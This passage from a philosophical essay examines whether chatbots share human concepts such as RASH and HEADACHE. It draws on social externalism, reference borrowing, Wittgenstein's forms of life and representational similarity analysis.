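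When a doctor corrects them, people usually accept that they were wrong about the disease, which favours Burge's reading. A critic could say that the man had his own concept, which covered thighs as well as joints, and only picked the wrong word for it. But then he should tell the doctor that this is what *he* means by "arthritis", and people rarely do that.

### Butlin's argument for chatbots

In a 2021 article, Patrick Butlin denied that GPT-3 could represent rashes but argued that a medical chatbot could share our concept of them.

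1. A medical chatbot could have concepts of some kind, because its job is to find out about patients' bodies and it would need to combine what it represents in new ways.
2. When a thinker connects a concept with a word, the word's meaning in the community helps to fix what the concept refers to.
3. Whatever makes this happen in people would also make it happen in such a chatbot.
4. So the concept that the chatbot connects with "rash" could refer to rashes, as ours does.

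According to Butlin, a chatbot gets a concept through the word for it. To do this, the chatbot only has to use the word, as people also do before they understand a word well. The account therefore need not be circular, even though the chatbot needs the concept to understand the word.

Philosophers disagree about how a word's meaning fixes what a concept refers to. Butlin took three existing explanations and argued that a chatbot would have our concepts on any of them, without trying to settle which is right.

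Burge and Putnam relied on deference, which Butlin takes to be a disposition to change how one uses a concept, and the word for it, on learning that experts use it differently. Suppose a chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, so it calls a marker-pen drawing on a user's skin a tattoo. She corrects it, and it stops using the word for pen marks. Butlin says this would give us reason to credit it with the concept TATTOO. The same would go for HEADACHE if the chatbot had been counting sore scalps as headaches and stopped when a doctor corrected it. With technical terms such as "shingles", the chatbot might be one of the experts.

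Current chatbots accept corrections readily, but a correction often lasts for only one conversation, because the model's parameters don't change until its developers train it again. Chatbots also sometimes defer to users who are wrong. Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction but would probably argue with a stranger. A chatbot that deferred to everybody would be following whoever spoke to it last rather than deferring to experts. On this explanation, whether a particular chatbot has our concept depends partly on whom it defers to.

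Laura and François Schroeter proposed a different explanation in 2016. People usually take it for granted that a word refers to the same thing whoever uses it, and this links their concepts into a tradition with a common reference. Someone who first hears of "prairie style" from an architect gets a concept that refers to whatever the phrase refers to. Similarly, when a user types "headache", a chatbot draws on what it has stored about headaches without first working out whether the user's headaches are the same sort of thing. It should make an exception when a word has a different sense, as when she calls her tax return a headache, or says that her head began to hurt at the Edinburgh Military Tattoo, where "tattoo" means a display by marching bands.

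Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan explained how thinkers share concepts by looking at what they keep track of. On their theories, a concept refers to what the thinker uses it to track, and other people's remarks can help with this. If I can't recognise a curlew, a wading bird with a distinctive call, but my friend tells me whenever she hears one, I can keep track of curlews through her. Fodor compared this to using a scientific instrument. A chatbot could similarly track headaches with an internal state that becomes active when users say they have one, and it could track tattoos through what users say about their skin. Users sometimes exaggerate or lie, but people also make mistakes when they rely on their own eyes.

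One objection is that the chatbot's state tracks the *word* "headache" even better than it tracks headaches. But my thoughts about curlews also track my friend's remarks better than they track the birds. Butlin can answer that the chatbot's job concerns people's heads and not their words. That answer relies on the first step of his argument, though, so tracking alone can't establish what the chatbot's state is about.

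### Borrowing every concept

Putnam himself rejected this conclusion. In 1981 he discussed a machine that could pass for a person in Turing's game, and argued that its words referred to nothing because they were not connected to perception or action. People can see an apple and say so, or say that they will buy apples and then buy some. Two such machines, Putnam wrote, would keep talking to each other in the same way even if the rest of the world disappeared. In 1990 the philosopher Donald Davidson also argued that a machine confined to typed conversation could not mean anything by its words, because it lacked the necessary interaction with the things people talk about.

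Putnam's case is strong against two machines that talk only to each other. It is weaker against a medical chatbot, because a patient's headache causes her to type, and the chatbot's answer may cause her to take a tablet. These are ways into and out of language, though they go through another person, and without patients the chatbot would have nobody to diagnose.

But Putnam could borrow the concept BEECH from botanists only because he already had concepts such as TREE and LEAF, and he could have gone to look at a beech. A chatbot that works only with text would have to borrow practically everything. This may be possible for reference, since the people it borrows from have contact with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the possibility with a story about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a chamber that cuts him off from all sensation. His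 only contact with anyone is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and one day writes "Get me out of here!"

Most people would probably agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is human, and we naturally imagine him wanting to get out. The story is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference in someone who can already think, but it doesn't help us decide whether a machine can think.

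### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen's main argument is about the words a model produces, not the concepts behind them. They imagine ants at a picnic that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

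Luke knows nothing about Peano except what he has read in this one false sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, yet when he uses the name "Peano", he refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the name's history. Luke picked it up from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain going back to people who knew Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence has picked up the name too. Critics such as Bender and Koller object that models receive only the forms of words, but these forms also have a history of being used to refer, and Luke didn't need to know that history for his word to refer to Peano.

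The argument then depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots look much more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have proved it. Their argument could also cover a model that has only learned to predict text, whereas Butlin excludes such a model because of its purpose. Søgaard objects that Butlin's division, like Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to history, allows one network to refer to things while an identical one doesn't. This would happen if a model were already so good that post-training didn't change it. He thinks the consequences quickly become absurd, since people copy models all the time.

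This is odd, but an externalist already has to accept something similar. Burge's patient is exactly the same in both communities, yet has different thoughts in each. The copies are odder because they could run side by side and answer the same person's question. This is a reason to look more closely at what each copy is doing now, as well as how its developers made it.

### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

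Saul Kripke, whose 1970 lectures made the historical account of names famous, added that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If I hear of Napoleon and decide to give his name to my pet aardvark, my use of the name no longer refers to the emperor. So perhaps a model can't borrow our words, because it doesn't intend anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since children use names successfully without ever thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They say it is an open question whether a model could have even such a slight intention, and that the answer may depend on whether intending something requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

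Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a general intention to speak like everyone else wouldn't be enough to give a model's words meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see the cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she has said something false, so what she said depends on which kind of bat she meant. A model that prints the same sentence has no such intention, so in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

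Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Sita's intention needn't be a conscious thought, as long as her concept of the animal causes her to say "bat". They argue that a model has nothing comparable, partly because it turns the letters of "bat" into the same numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. But the numbers are the same only at the first stage of processing. Later stages adjust them according to the surrounding words, so they differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that the model couldn't mean one kind of bat, though it doesn't prove that it does. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own undemanding standard, the question is then whether the state that causes the model to write "bat" represents the animal at all.

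Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the usefulness of chatbots by comparing them to ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand. Someone who finds the sentence can read it as if a person had written it, and may even learn something from it. They think we do the same with chatbots, and choose the reading that is likely to teach us most. This explains how a reader can learn from an ambiguous answer, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the answers are so often right. If ants regularly traced correct medical advice, we would want to know how they did it.

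### Photocopies and Marion Starlight

Words can also refer when the thing that produced them has no intentions. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a language model's words might borrow their reference in the same way, even though models, unlike photocopiers, write new sentences.

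Their answer starts with a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program takes the name from one piece of human writing and the structure from another. If a program that picked words at random printed a true sentence, by contrast, it would be an accident, as with the ants. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are more like the program that swaps names. They produce text that makes sense when trained on text that makes sense, and would presumably produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish.

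Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community that writes the same sentences as we do but means something different by them. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same numbers as one trained on ours. This is a fair point against saying that a model responds to meaning as such. But it doesn't show that the two models' words refer to the same things or to nothing, because Burge's patient would also be the same in either community, and yet his words would refer to different things.

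Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right about borrowed reference, showing that a chatbot's words refer is only part of showing that it shares our concepts. A photocopier can print a word that refers to rashes without having the concept RASH.

They also describe a case that borrowing doesn't easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and use the new name to state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet attacking the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed when the Reign of Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model couldn't have taken the reference from its training text.

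Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same instructions, so the reference need not come from the person who wrote them. They think the simpler explanation is that the model intended the name for him. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well, so the case would be evidence that the model has some. Someone who rejects interpretationism can resist this conclusion, and a test of the model's internals would be more persuasive. If researchers found that a feature for Robespierre was active whenever the model wrote "Marion Starlight", and that changing this feature changed the facts the model gave, the claim would have evidence beyond the text.

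### A machine that says "high risk"

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to machines that don't hold conversations. They imagine a bank that refuses a mortgage to a woman called Lucie because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number a statement about her finances. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but Cappelen and Dever think these don't contain the answer, just as the threads of a banknote don't explain its value.

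Cappelen and Dever don't think existing externalist theories fit machines either. On Kripke's account, someone first names a thing, and later speakers intend to keep the same reference. SmartCredit never named anything and has no intentions. They therefore look for something else in its history that could fix what its output refers to, and they suggest its training. Programmers gave the network thousands of cases that people had marked as high or low risk, and adjusted it until its answers matched. In their view, this training connects its output with the property of being high risk.

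If a programmer wrongly marks three reliable customers as high risk, it is unclear whether the network has learned about high risk or about being either high risk or one of those three people. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the interpretation that gives the machine's users the most knowledge. This usually produces sensible answers, but they accept that the best interpretation can depend on what the bank plans to do with the score. The meaning of the network's output could then change with the bank's lending policy even if the network stayed the same, which is hard to accept if we want that meaning to explain how the network behaves.

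In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Cappelen and Dever now make the much stronger claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with people, which knows, believes and wants things. Their earlier argument about SmartCredit doesn't support this, since a credit-scoring network's output could be about high risk without the network wanting anything.

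### Mary, Helen Keller and the concept of pain

Social externalism seems least plausible for sensations. A chatbot can learn a great deal about headaches from medical books, but it has presumably never had one. Some philosophers think there are phenomenal concepts, which nobody can have without having had a certain kind of experience. If HEADACHE and RED are concepts of this kind, a machine without experiences can't get them from our words.

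The best-known example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who in 1982 imagined a scientist called Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts. Philosophers who wanted to avoid this conclusion, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, answered that Mary gains a new concept for thinking about a fact she already knew through other concepts.

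Derek Ball replied in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts. Mary has read and used the word "red" all her life, so if social externalism is true, she already has the concept it expresses. While still in the room, she can think that seeing red is a conscious experience. People outside think so too, and would say it in the same words. If their thought used a special concept that Mary lacked, she wouldn't be agreeing with them, which seems wrong. The alternative is that people outside have two concepts for the one word "red", an ordinary one that Mary shares and a phenomenal one that she doesn't.

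Ball's argument shows that Mary can discuss colours with the rest of us, but it seems less successful in showing that she gains no concept when she leaves the room. Having two concepts for one word isn't so strange, since a thinker can have two concepts of one man without realising they are of the same man. When Mary first sees a tomato and thinks "So *that* is red", she seems to be connecting two ways of thinking about the colour. But if a doctor had told her in the room that rashes are often red, she would have understood him. A chatbot needs no more than this to share the concept that people use in conversation.

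Butlin supports this with the case of Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in infancy. She learned to read and write, earned a degree and became an author and public speaker, and it would be hard to maintain that she didn't understand the word "red". Her case is less useful for the concept HEADACHE, because she could feel pain. The few people born unable to feel pain are a closer comparison. They have to learn from others which injuries hurt, but they can surely understand a friend who complains of a headache. Still, they have many other sensations, while a text-only chatbot presumably has none.

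Some externalists, such as Jessica Brown and Sanford Goldberg, accept that people can share a concept without understanding it fully but think there is a limit. Burge gave the example of someone who thinks an orang-utan is a fruit drink. If he says he had an orang-utan for breakfast, we conclude that he has the wrong word, not that he believes he drank an ape. In another of Burge's examples, a man suspects that sofas are really religious objects, and it is natural to say that he has the concept SOFA and a strange theory about it. A medical chatbot is much closer to the man with the sofas, since it applies the word "headache" to the right cases and can correctly state their usual causes. We can't tell from the human examples whether a complete lack of experience would put it beyond the limit.

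### Same reference, different conception

If Butlin is right, a doctor and a chatbot can contradict each other about a rash on dark skin even though they draw different inferences. Both use RASH to refer to rashes, and the one that misses the rash is wrong. We judge a medical student who makes the same mistake in the same way, which gives Butlin's view a considerable advantage over the view that every inference helps determine which concept someone has.

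Sharing words may also give concepts the same cognitive significance. The philosopher Simon Prosser pointed out in 2018 that people don't normally have to interpret one another's words. If someone tells me that beech trees are native to Britain, I can infer that there have been beeches in Britain for thousands of years without first deciding what the speaker means by "beech". If people and chatbots share concepts through language, they shouldn't normally have to interpret each other's words either. The exceptions would be words like "he" and "bat", which people also have to interpret when they talk to each other.

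Two speakers can refer to the same thing without having similar conceptions of it. Putnam and a botanist both referred to beeches, but Putnam could not identify one. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World (2026)* similarly grants that the history of words may explain how a model's words are connected with earlier human uses, but finds that externalism leaves something out of the description. For example, two medical chatbots might have learned "rash" from the same books and use it to refer to the same thing, but someone would have to test them to discover that one regularly misses rashes on dark skin.

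Because what a concept refers to depends largely on things outside the thinker, Butlin's argument requires less of a machine than the argument from functional roles. The chatbot doesn't need to be organised like a person or draw all the inferences that a doctor draws. It needs some concepts of its own and the right connection to the people whose words it uses. The argument doesn't require machines to have minds fully like ours, but it does assume that a machine can have concepts at all and that a single account of reference fits both people and machines. Butlin defended the first assumption by considering what a chatbot is for, but anyone who thinks that having a concept also requires a body or a life among other people will reject it.

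## The view that concepts belong to a shared way of life

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that one way people could learn the word "pain" is as something to say in place of crying. A child falls over and cries, and adults teach her to say that it hurts. The word then belongs with other things people do, such as complaining, comforting and fetching a plaster. Wittgenstein called a shared pattern of activities and reactions a form of life. Many of his followers think that having a concept means being able to take part in such a pattern. Sandis writes in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals* that "to share a concept is to share a form of life", and adds that animals may therefore have concepts that we lack. On this view, a chatbot might use our word "rash" to refer to rashes and still not have our concept, because it never itches, worries or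 examines anyone.

### A series that two rules fit

The argument for this view starts with a lesson in arithmetic. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2, and he correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When she objects, he says he is going on in the same way as before. Two rules fit everything he had written up to 1,000:

- Add 2 every time.
- Add 2 up to 1,000, and add 4 after that.

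Both rules give the same first 500 numbers and diverge at the next one, which is 1,002 under the first rule and 1,004 under the second. A longer lesson wouldn't help, because wherever it stopped, another rule would match it up to that point and then differ.

The teacher had probably never thought about what comes after 1,000, and she can't have thought about every step of an endless series, so her past thoughts don't establish that she meant the first rule all along. If she explains "add 2" with a further rule, the pupil can misunderstand that one too. In 1982 Saul Kripke argued that her dispositions don't establish which rule she meant either. She would sometimes make slips with very long numbers, and we can't tell from a list of what she would write which entries are slips.

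Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule can't always depend on interpreting it. After the usual training in adding 2, people simply write 1,002 after 1,000. They agree with one another and correct anyone who writes something else. If people reacted to the training very differently, there would be no practice of adding 2, and nothing for a pupil to get wrong. Wittgenstein distinguished this agreement, which he called agreement in form of life, from agreement in opinions. People need it before they can have opinions about sums at all, so it doesn't mean that they decide sums by majority vote.

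A critic can point out that the whole community has also written only a finite number of sums, so two different rules fit its history too. Wittgenstein is better understood as denying that we need a hidden fact to pick out the right rule. The objection would be serious if agreement were supposed to be such a fact. A harder question is whether a whole community can be wrong. Many doctors have missed rashes on dark skin, and we want to say that the rashes were there anyway. Wittgenstein's followers can say so, because medical practice includes ways of finding these mistakes, such as examining the skin again or taking a biopsy.

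Machines face the pupil's problem because many rules fit any finite set of training examples. The small network that added numbers by turning them into angles correctly added new pairs. On Wittgenstein's view, its strange method doesn't count against it, because what matters is whether it continues as we do. But it doesn't take part in the rest of the practice, in which people correct one another and accept correction.

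### The lion and the stone

Wittgenstein also wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he had described travellers who speak the language of a foreign country but can't make sense of its people. The remark about the lion seems exaggerated. Lions eat, sleep and look after their young, so we would have a fair idea of what a lion meant by "I'm hungry". A chatbot, by contrast, has none of these needs, but we easily understand the sentences it writes. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that we understand them because the words already have a place in our own lives, which leaves open whether the chatbot means anything by them.

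In section 281 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says we can describe something as having sensations, seeing, being blind, or being conscious or unconscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". A stone can't see, but it would be odd to call it blind, and similarly odd to call a text-only chatbot blind. Wittgenstein's followers can use this to answer the comparison between the chatbot and a person blind from birth. Neither has seen a rash, but the blind person shares almost all of the life in which people notice rashes, complain about them and treat them.

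In section 284, Wittgenstein contrasts a stone, which we can hardly imagine feeling pain, with a wriggling fly, to which the idea of pain applies at once. He doesn't claim there that only living things can have sensations. In *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) points out that something could resemble a living human being in the relevant ways without being human or alive.

### Answering for what one says

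The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains what taking part in a practice involves. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares a person with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable. But a person who says it commits herself to the thing being coloured and can't consistently add that it is green. If someone challenges her, she may have to give a reason, for instance that she saw it in daylight. Other people keep track of what she has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it. For Brandom, having the concept RED means being able to make, defend and challenge claims in this way.

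A chatbot does far better than the parrot, since it can draw the inferences and offer reasons. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system adjusts what it does to the rules of a practice. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the town's replica of the Eiffel Tower. A norm-responsible speaker also treats what she says as her own commitment, which she must defend or withdraw. Leighton thinks current models lack this completely. A model may accept the correction that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, and then name Sydney again in the next conversation. Giving it a memory wouldn't be enough, because a system can retrieve an old statement without treating it as something to answer for. Responsibility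 therefore stays with the developers, the organisations that deploy the model, and the users.

Forgetting a correction isn't good evidence that someone lacks a concept. A patient with severe amnesia may repeat a mistake he admitted an hour ago, but we don't conclude that he lacks the concept CAPITAL. Leighton says that better training won't close the gap, but limits the claim to current kinds of model. These statements are compatible if the distinction is conceptual but the question of which systems are responsible is empirical. A program that kept a record of its advice and defended or withdrew it over several months would be harder to dismiss, though it would still be unclear what the program could lose by being wrong.

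This was the main concern of the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Jonas had traced an animal's concern for itself to its need to stay alive, but Haugeland was thinking about a person's concern for who she is. He argued that only someone with this concern can care about guilt or self-respect, or really understand what they read. For example, readers who have wanted to avoid being stared at will understand why a man with eczema on his hands keeps his gloves on throughout his daughter's wedding.

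But a current chatbot can also explain the gloves and suggest how the man might feel if a guest asked about them. If following the story required caring about oneself, a chatbot shouldn't be able to do this. Haugeland's defenders can say that the model learned from people who did care. That explains where the ability came from but doesn't show that the model lacks it. Haugeland's point seems more convincing about what the model can't do itself, such as feel embarrassed by something that happens at a wedding.

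The sociologist Harry Collins argues that people learn a language by becoming members of a society, and that specialists learn their technical language in a similar way. Collins spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their research. In 2006, he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. So people can learn to talk about a practice like an expert without doing the work. This makes it harder to deny that a chatbot shares doctors' concepts merely because it has never examined a patient.

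But Collins learned from people who could correct him and include him in their conversations. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledges "startling improvements" in how machines handle language, but complains that ChatGPT has "no moral compass" because it produces fabrications as fluently as facts. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, compare the way models gather data with the way gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper. To make such a decision, a physicist has to know whom to take seriously, and newcomers learn much of this from colleagues. Developers can train models to fabricate less, and people who grew up in a society also make things up. But someone who invents a reference usually knows that he is breaking a rule, and Collins's objection is most persuasive if he means that models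 have no such rule.

### Readings of Wittgenstein that favour machines

Philosophers disagree about which side Wittgenstein would have taken. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, divides them into antagonists, who use his work to argue against artificial intelligence, and compatibilists, who think his work supports it. Hubert Dreyfus was an antagonist because he thought nobody could program a form of life. Compatibilists point out that Wittgenstein once described thinking as "operating with signs", which sounds much like what computers do. Penco also reports a gap that Casey found in 1988 in the argument against machines. If only human beings and things sufficiently like them can think, and machines aren't sufficiently like them, then machines don't think now, but it doesn't follow that they never will.

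Penco sides with the compatibilists but warns against treating human and machine intelligence as the same. If understanding a language means mastering a technique, it is hard to deny that chatbots understand one, though their technique may differ from ours as an aeroplane's flight differs from a bird's. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a model needs. They start with feelings, perception and physical contact and take years to reach abstract ideas, whereas a model starts with the finished products of civilisation. Models may also sort things into groups that people can't grasp. Wittgenstein thought that people learn some judgements, such as whether an expression of feeling is genuine, only through experience. A doctor may need this kind of judgement to tell when a patient is making light of a painful rash.

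Sunday Grève argues that a machine could fully share the human form of life. He imagines a history in which people have always lived alongside about as many humanoid robots, and for thousands of years no one notices the difference. The robots eat, digest and reproduce, and perhaps differ from people only in the brain and nerves. Then someone discovers what is inside their heads. Sunday Grève thinks neither group would have a good reason to deny that the other is intelligent or conscious, because their words for such things developed to describe what both groups share. He argues that our own words are the same in this respect, since people developed them when they knew almost nothing about brains. If so, they would apply to such robots too.

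Searle thought that once we found no brain in a robot's head, we should conclude it was only an ingenious dummy. In reply, Sunday Grève imagines that your best friend's head pops open during dinner to reveal wires, and your friend calmly explains the situation. He doubts you would decide your friend had never been conscious.

Most people probably wouldn't doubt that a robot friend was conscious, at least while the friend was talking. But people used the word "gold" for thousands of years before they knew about atoms, and fool's gold still isn't gold. Perhaps "conscious" likewise refers to something hidden that people have and robots lack. This is less likely in the imagined history, where people always counted robots among conscious things, but in our history they didn't, so it isn't clear that the conclusion carries over. Sunday Grève can answer that people learn words like "pain" from what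 others openly do, not from samples of a hidden substance. His argument gives us a good reason to treat the friend as conscious, but we could still be mistaken.

Sunday Grève's argument also gives little support to the idea that chatbots share human concepts. He deliberately sets a high standard, under which robots would need near-perfect versions of human functions such as sweating, sleeping and going through puberty. He even denies that any other known animal shares part of the human form of life. In his view, a dog's fear resembles human fear but isn't an imperfect version of it. To meet this standard, a chatbot would have to resemble us far more than a dog does.

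### Why the same organisation is not enough

Wittgenstein gave a reason to reject parity of mind without appealing to biology. Suppose someone sits in a room hoping that a friend will bring him money. If one minute of this took place where nobody had ever used money, it wouldn't be a minute of hoping for money, even if everything in his head were the same. What he is thinking depends partly on what happened before and after, and on institutions outside the room.

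If this is right, no internal organisation is enough for having a concept like MONEY, in a brain or in a computer. The argument applies equally to an exact copy of a human brain in the wrong surroundings, so it isn't a prejudice in favour of living tissue. It also allows that a machine with the right history and place among people could have such concepts. Fuchs, by contrast, holds that robots can't share our form of life, because they aren't alive.

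A functionalist could bring the two views closer together by including the surroundings in the concept's role, as Harman did with perception and action. But then examining a machine would not be enough to tell whether it has the concept. An investigator would also have to find out how people treat what it says and what happens when it gets something wrong.

### Whether every concept depends on our needs

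The case against current chatbots depends on the claim that they can't take part in our practices because they don't have our needs. According to Stokhof, a practice has a point as well as rules, and the point depends on people's needs and the kind of bodies they have. We have a practice of treating rashes, for example, because rashes can itch, hurt and signal danger. The table lists what five concepts involve and what a text-only chatbot lacks.

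| Concept | What people do with it | What the chatbot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EVEN NUMBER | Continue a series and correct mistakes | Very little |
| RASH | Report, examine and treat rashes | Skin, itching and the chance to examine anyone |
| PROMISE | Bind themselves to do something | A reputation of its own to lose |
| SHAME | Mind how they appear to others | Any concern for how it appears |
| TRUST | Rely on someone who could let them down | Anything that others could put at risk |

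Even arithmetic gets its point from human needs, since people count things to share or trade them. A strict follower of Wittgenstein could therefore say that the chatbot lacks every concept in the table. But a practice can have a point for a community without having one for every member. Someone who will never need to divide anything by 17 can still learn how. Likewise, a colour-blind person can use the word "red", and a vet can treat a kind of mange that people never catch. If a chatbot continues the series correctly, explains its answers and corrects a pupil's slips, the fact that it has nothing to count seems a weak reason to deny that it has the concept EVEN NUMBER.

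The bottom three rows are different because people not only recognise promises, shame and trust in others, but also make promises, feel ashamed and trust people themselves. A chatbot may judge correctly that a landlord has broken a promise. But if it tells a patient, "I promise to ask about your rash tomorrow," its situation is more like one Wittgenstein imagined in section 250. We might teach a dog to howl as if it were in pain, but the surroundings needed for real pretending would still be missing. A chatbot with a scheduling program might even send the message the next day, but if it didn't, the patient would complain to the clinic, and the clinic would have to put things right.

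The chatbot may have some concept of a promise even if it can't make one. Someone who has sworn never to marry still knows what a marriage is, though unlike the chatbot, he could marry and has made other commitments that he had to keep. Without human needs, the chatbot can't take part in some practices in its own right, and it probably lacks some of what PROMISE, SHAME and TRUST involve. But this doesn't rule out every concept. RASH falls in between, since the chatbot can ask about rashes and give advice but can't have or examine them.

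### What happens when "understanding" travels

If people and machines share only part of a practice, we may wonder whether to say that the machine understands. Stokhof thinks that "understanding" is a travelling concept, one that stays recognisable but changes somewhat as people take it from one practice to another. "Explanation" is another such concept. Explaining why a friend is angry is different from explaining the result of an experiment, and neither is the only correct use of the concept. Understanding also comes in degrees and depends on a comparison. Someone who understands calculus well for a high-school student may not understand it well for an engineer.

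Applying the concept of understanding to machines takes it further from its ordinary use. Stokhof gives the example of a watch that reminds him every hour to stand up. It does this even when he is ill, because it can't judge whether the reminder suits his situation, so he doesn't credit it with understanding. More calculating power wouldn't be enough, since a pocket calculator only follows rules we already know. Randomness wouldn't help either, or we would have to say that a lottery machine understands. In conversation, we expect people to surprise us in ways that make sense afterwards, such as by bringing up a new but relevant subject. Many chatbots can now do this, at least for a while.

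Stokhof nevertheless doubts that the concept of understanding fully applies to chatbots. When people understand language, what they say is tied to what they can do besides speak. He says that calling what a text-only chatbot does "understanding language" is "forking the concept", using one word for two different abilities. A machine that both spoke and acted might reunite the two meanings, but he thinks that would also depend on whether people accepted it as a participant in their practices.

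On this view, whether machines share human concepts is partly a decision. Stokhof denies that anything goes, because practices have to serve some purpose and the world limits what will work. Suppose a clinic announces that its chatbot understands rashes. Patients may then expect it to notice what a doctor would, including things they didn't think to mention. If it can't, the clinic has used the word "understands" badly, and someone with meningitis could come to harm. Patients would have a better idea of what they can rely on if the clinic said that the chatbot can ask the usual questions and suggest when to see a doctor.

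## Whether machines organise things in the way people do

Most people would say a dog is more like a wolf than a car. Researchers can test whether a machine organises the three as people do without first settling what a concept is, and can do so for hundreds of things at once. These tests mainly compare conceptions, because how alike two things seem to someone depends on what that person knows about them.

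### Three pairs, worked by hand

People's ratings, brain activity and the numbers inside a neural network come in different units, so they can't be compared directly. In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, researchers instead show both systems the same items, measure how far apart each pair of items is within each system, and check whether ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order in both.

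Suppose people rate how different a dog, a wolf and a car are from one another on a scale from 0 to 10, and two machines give distances from 0 to 1. The ranks run from the closest pair to the furthest.

| Pair | People | Rank | Machine A | Rank | Machine B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 9 | 3 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Wolf and car | 8 | 2 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

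The usual score is the rank correlation, 1 − 6*S*/(*n*³ − *n*), where *n* is the number of pairs and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. With three pairs, *n*³ − *n* is 24. Machine A's ranks are the same as people's, so *S* is 0 and the score is 1, the highest possible. Machine B places the dog closer to the car than to the wolf. Its ranks differ from people's by 1, 2 and 1, so *S* is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and the score is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

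Three pairs are far too few for a real test. They can be ordered in only six ways, so a machine ordering them at random would get a perfect score one time in six. A study of 128 objects has 8,128 pairs, so a high score by luck is very unlikely.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the distances. A machine with distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11 would also score 1, although it treats a car as almost as doglike as a wolf. One with distances of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.90 would score only 0.5, although it differs from machine A only in swapping two nearly equal distances. The score also doesn't depend on why things are close. One machine might put dogs near wolves because both are animals, and another because both tend to be photographed in front of trees.

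The score also doesn't depend on what the items are. If a machine placed an oak, an elm and a lorry exactly as far apart as people place a dog, a wolf and a car, the score would be perfect. The researchers themselves pair dogs with dogs, by showing both systems the same word or picture. Only this pairing avoids Fodor and Lepore's objection that comparing two thinkers' inferences takes shared concepts for granted.

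### Asking for the odd one out

People use rating scales differently, so many researchers ask the simpler question of which of three things is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a large project in which people online judged photographs of 1,854 objects this way, three at a time. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. People might group a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but if it is wine, they might group the milk with the wine, because both are drinks.

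The project grew to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. These cover fewer than one in 200 of the roughly one billion possible sets of three, so researchers use them to build a map that predicts what people would choose for the rest. To build it, a program gives each object a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until objects that people keep together have similar lists.

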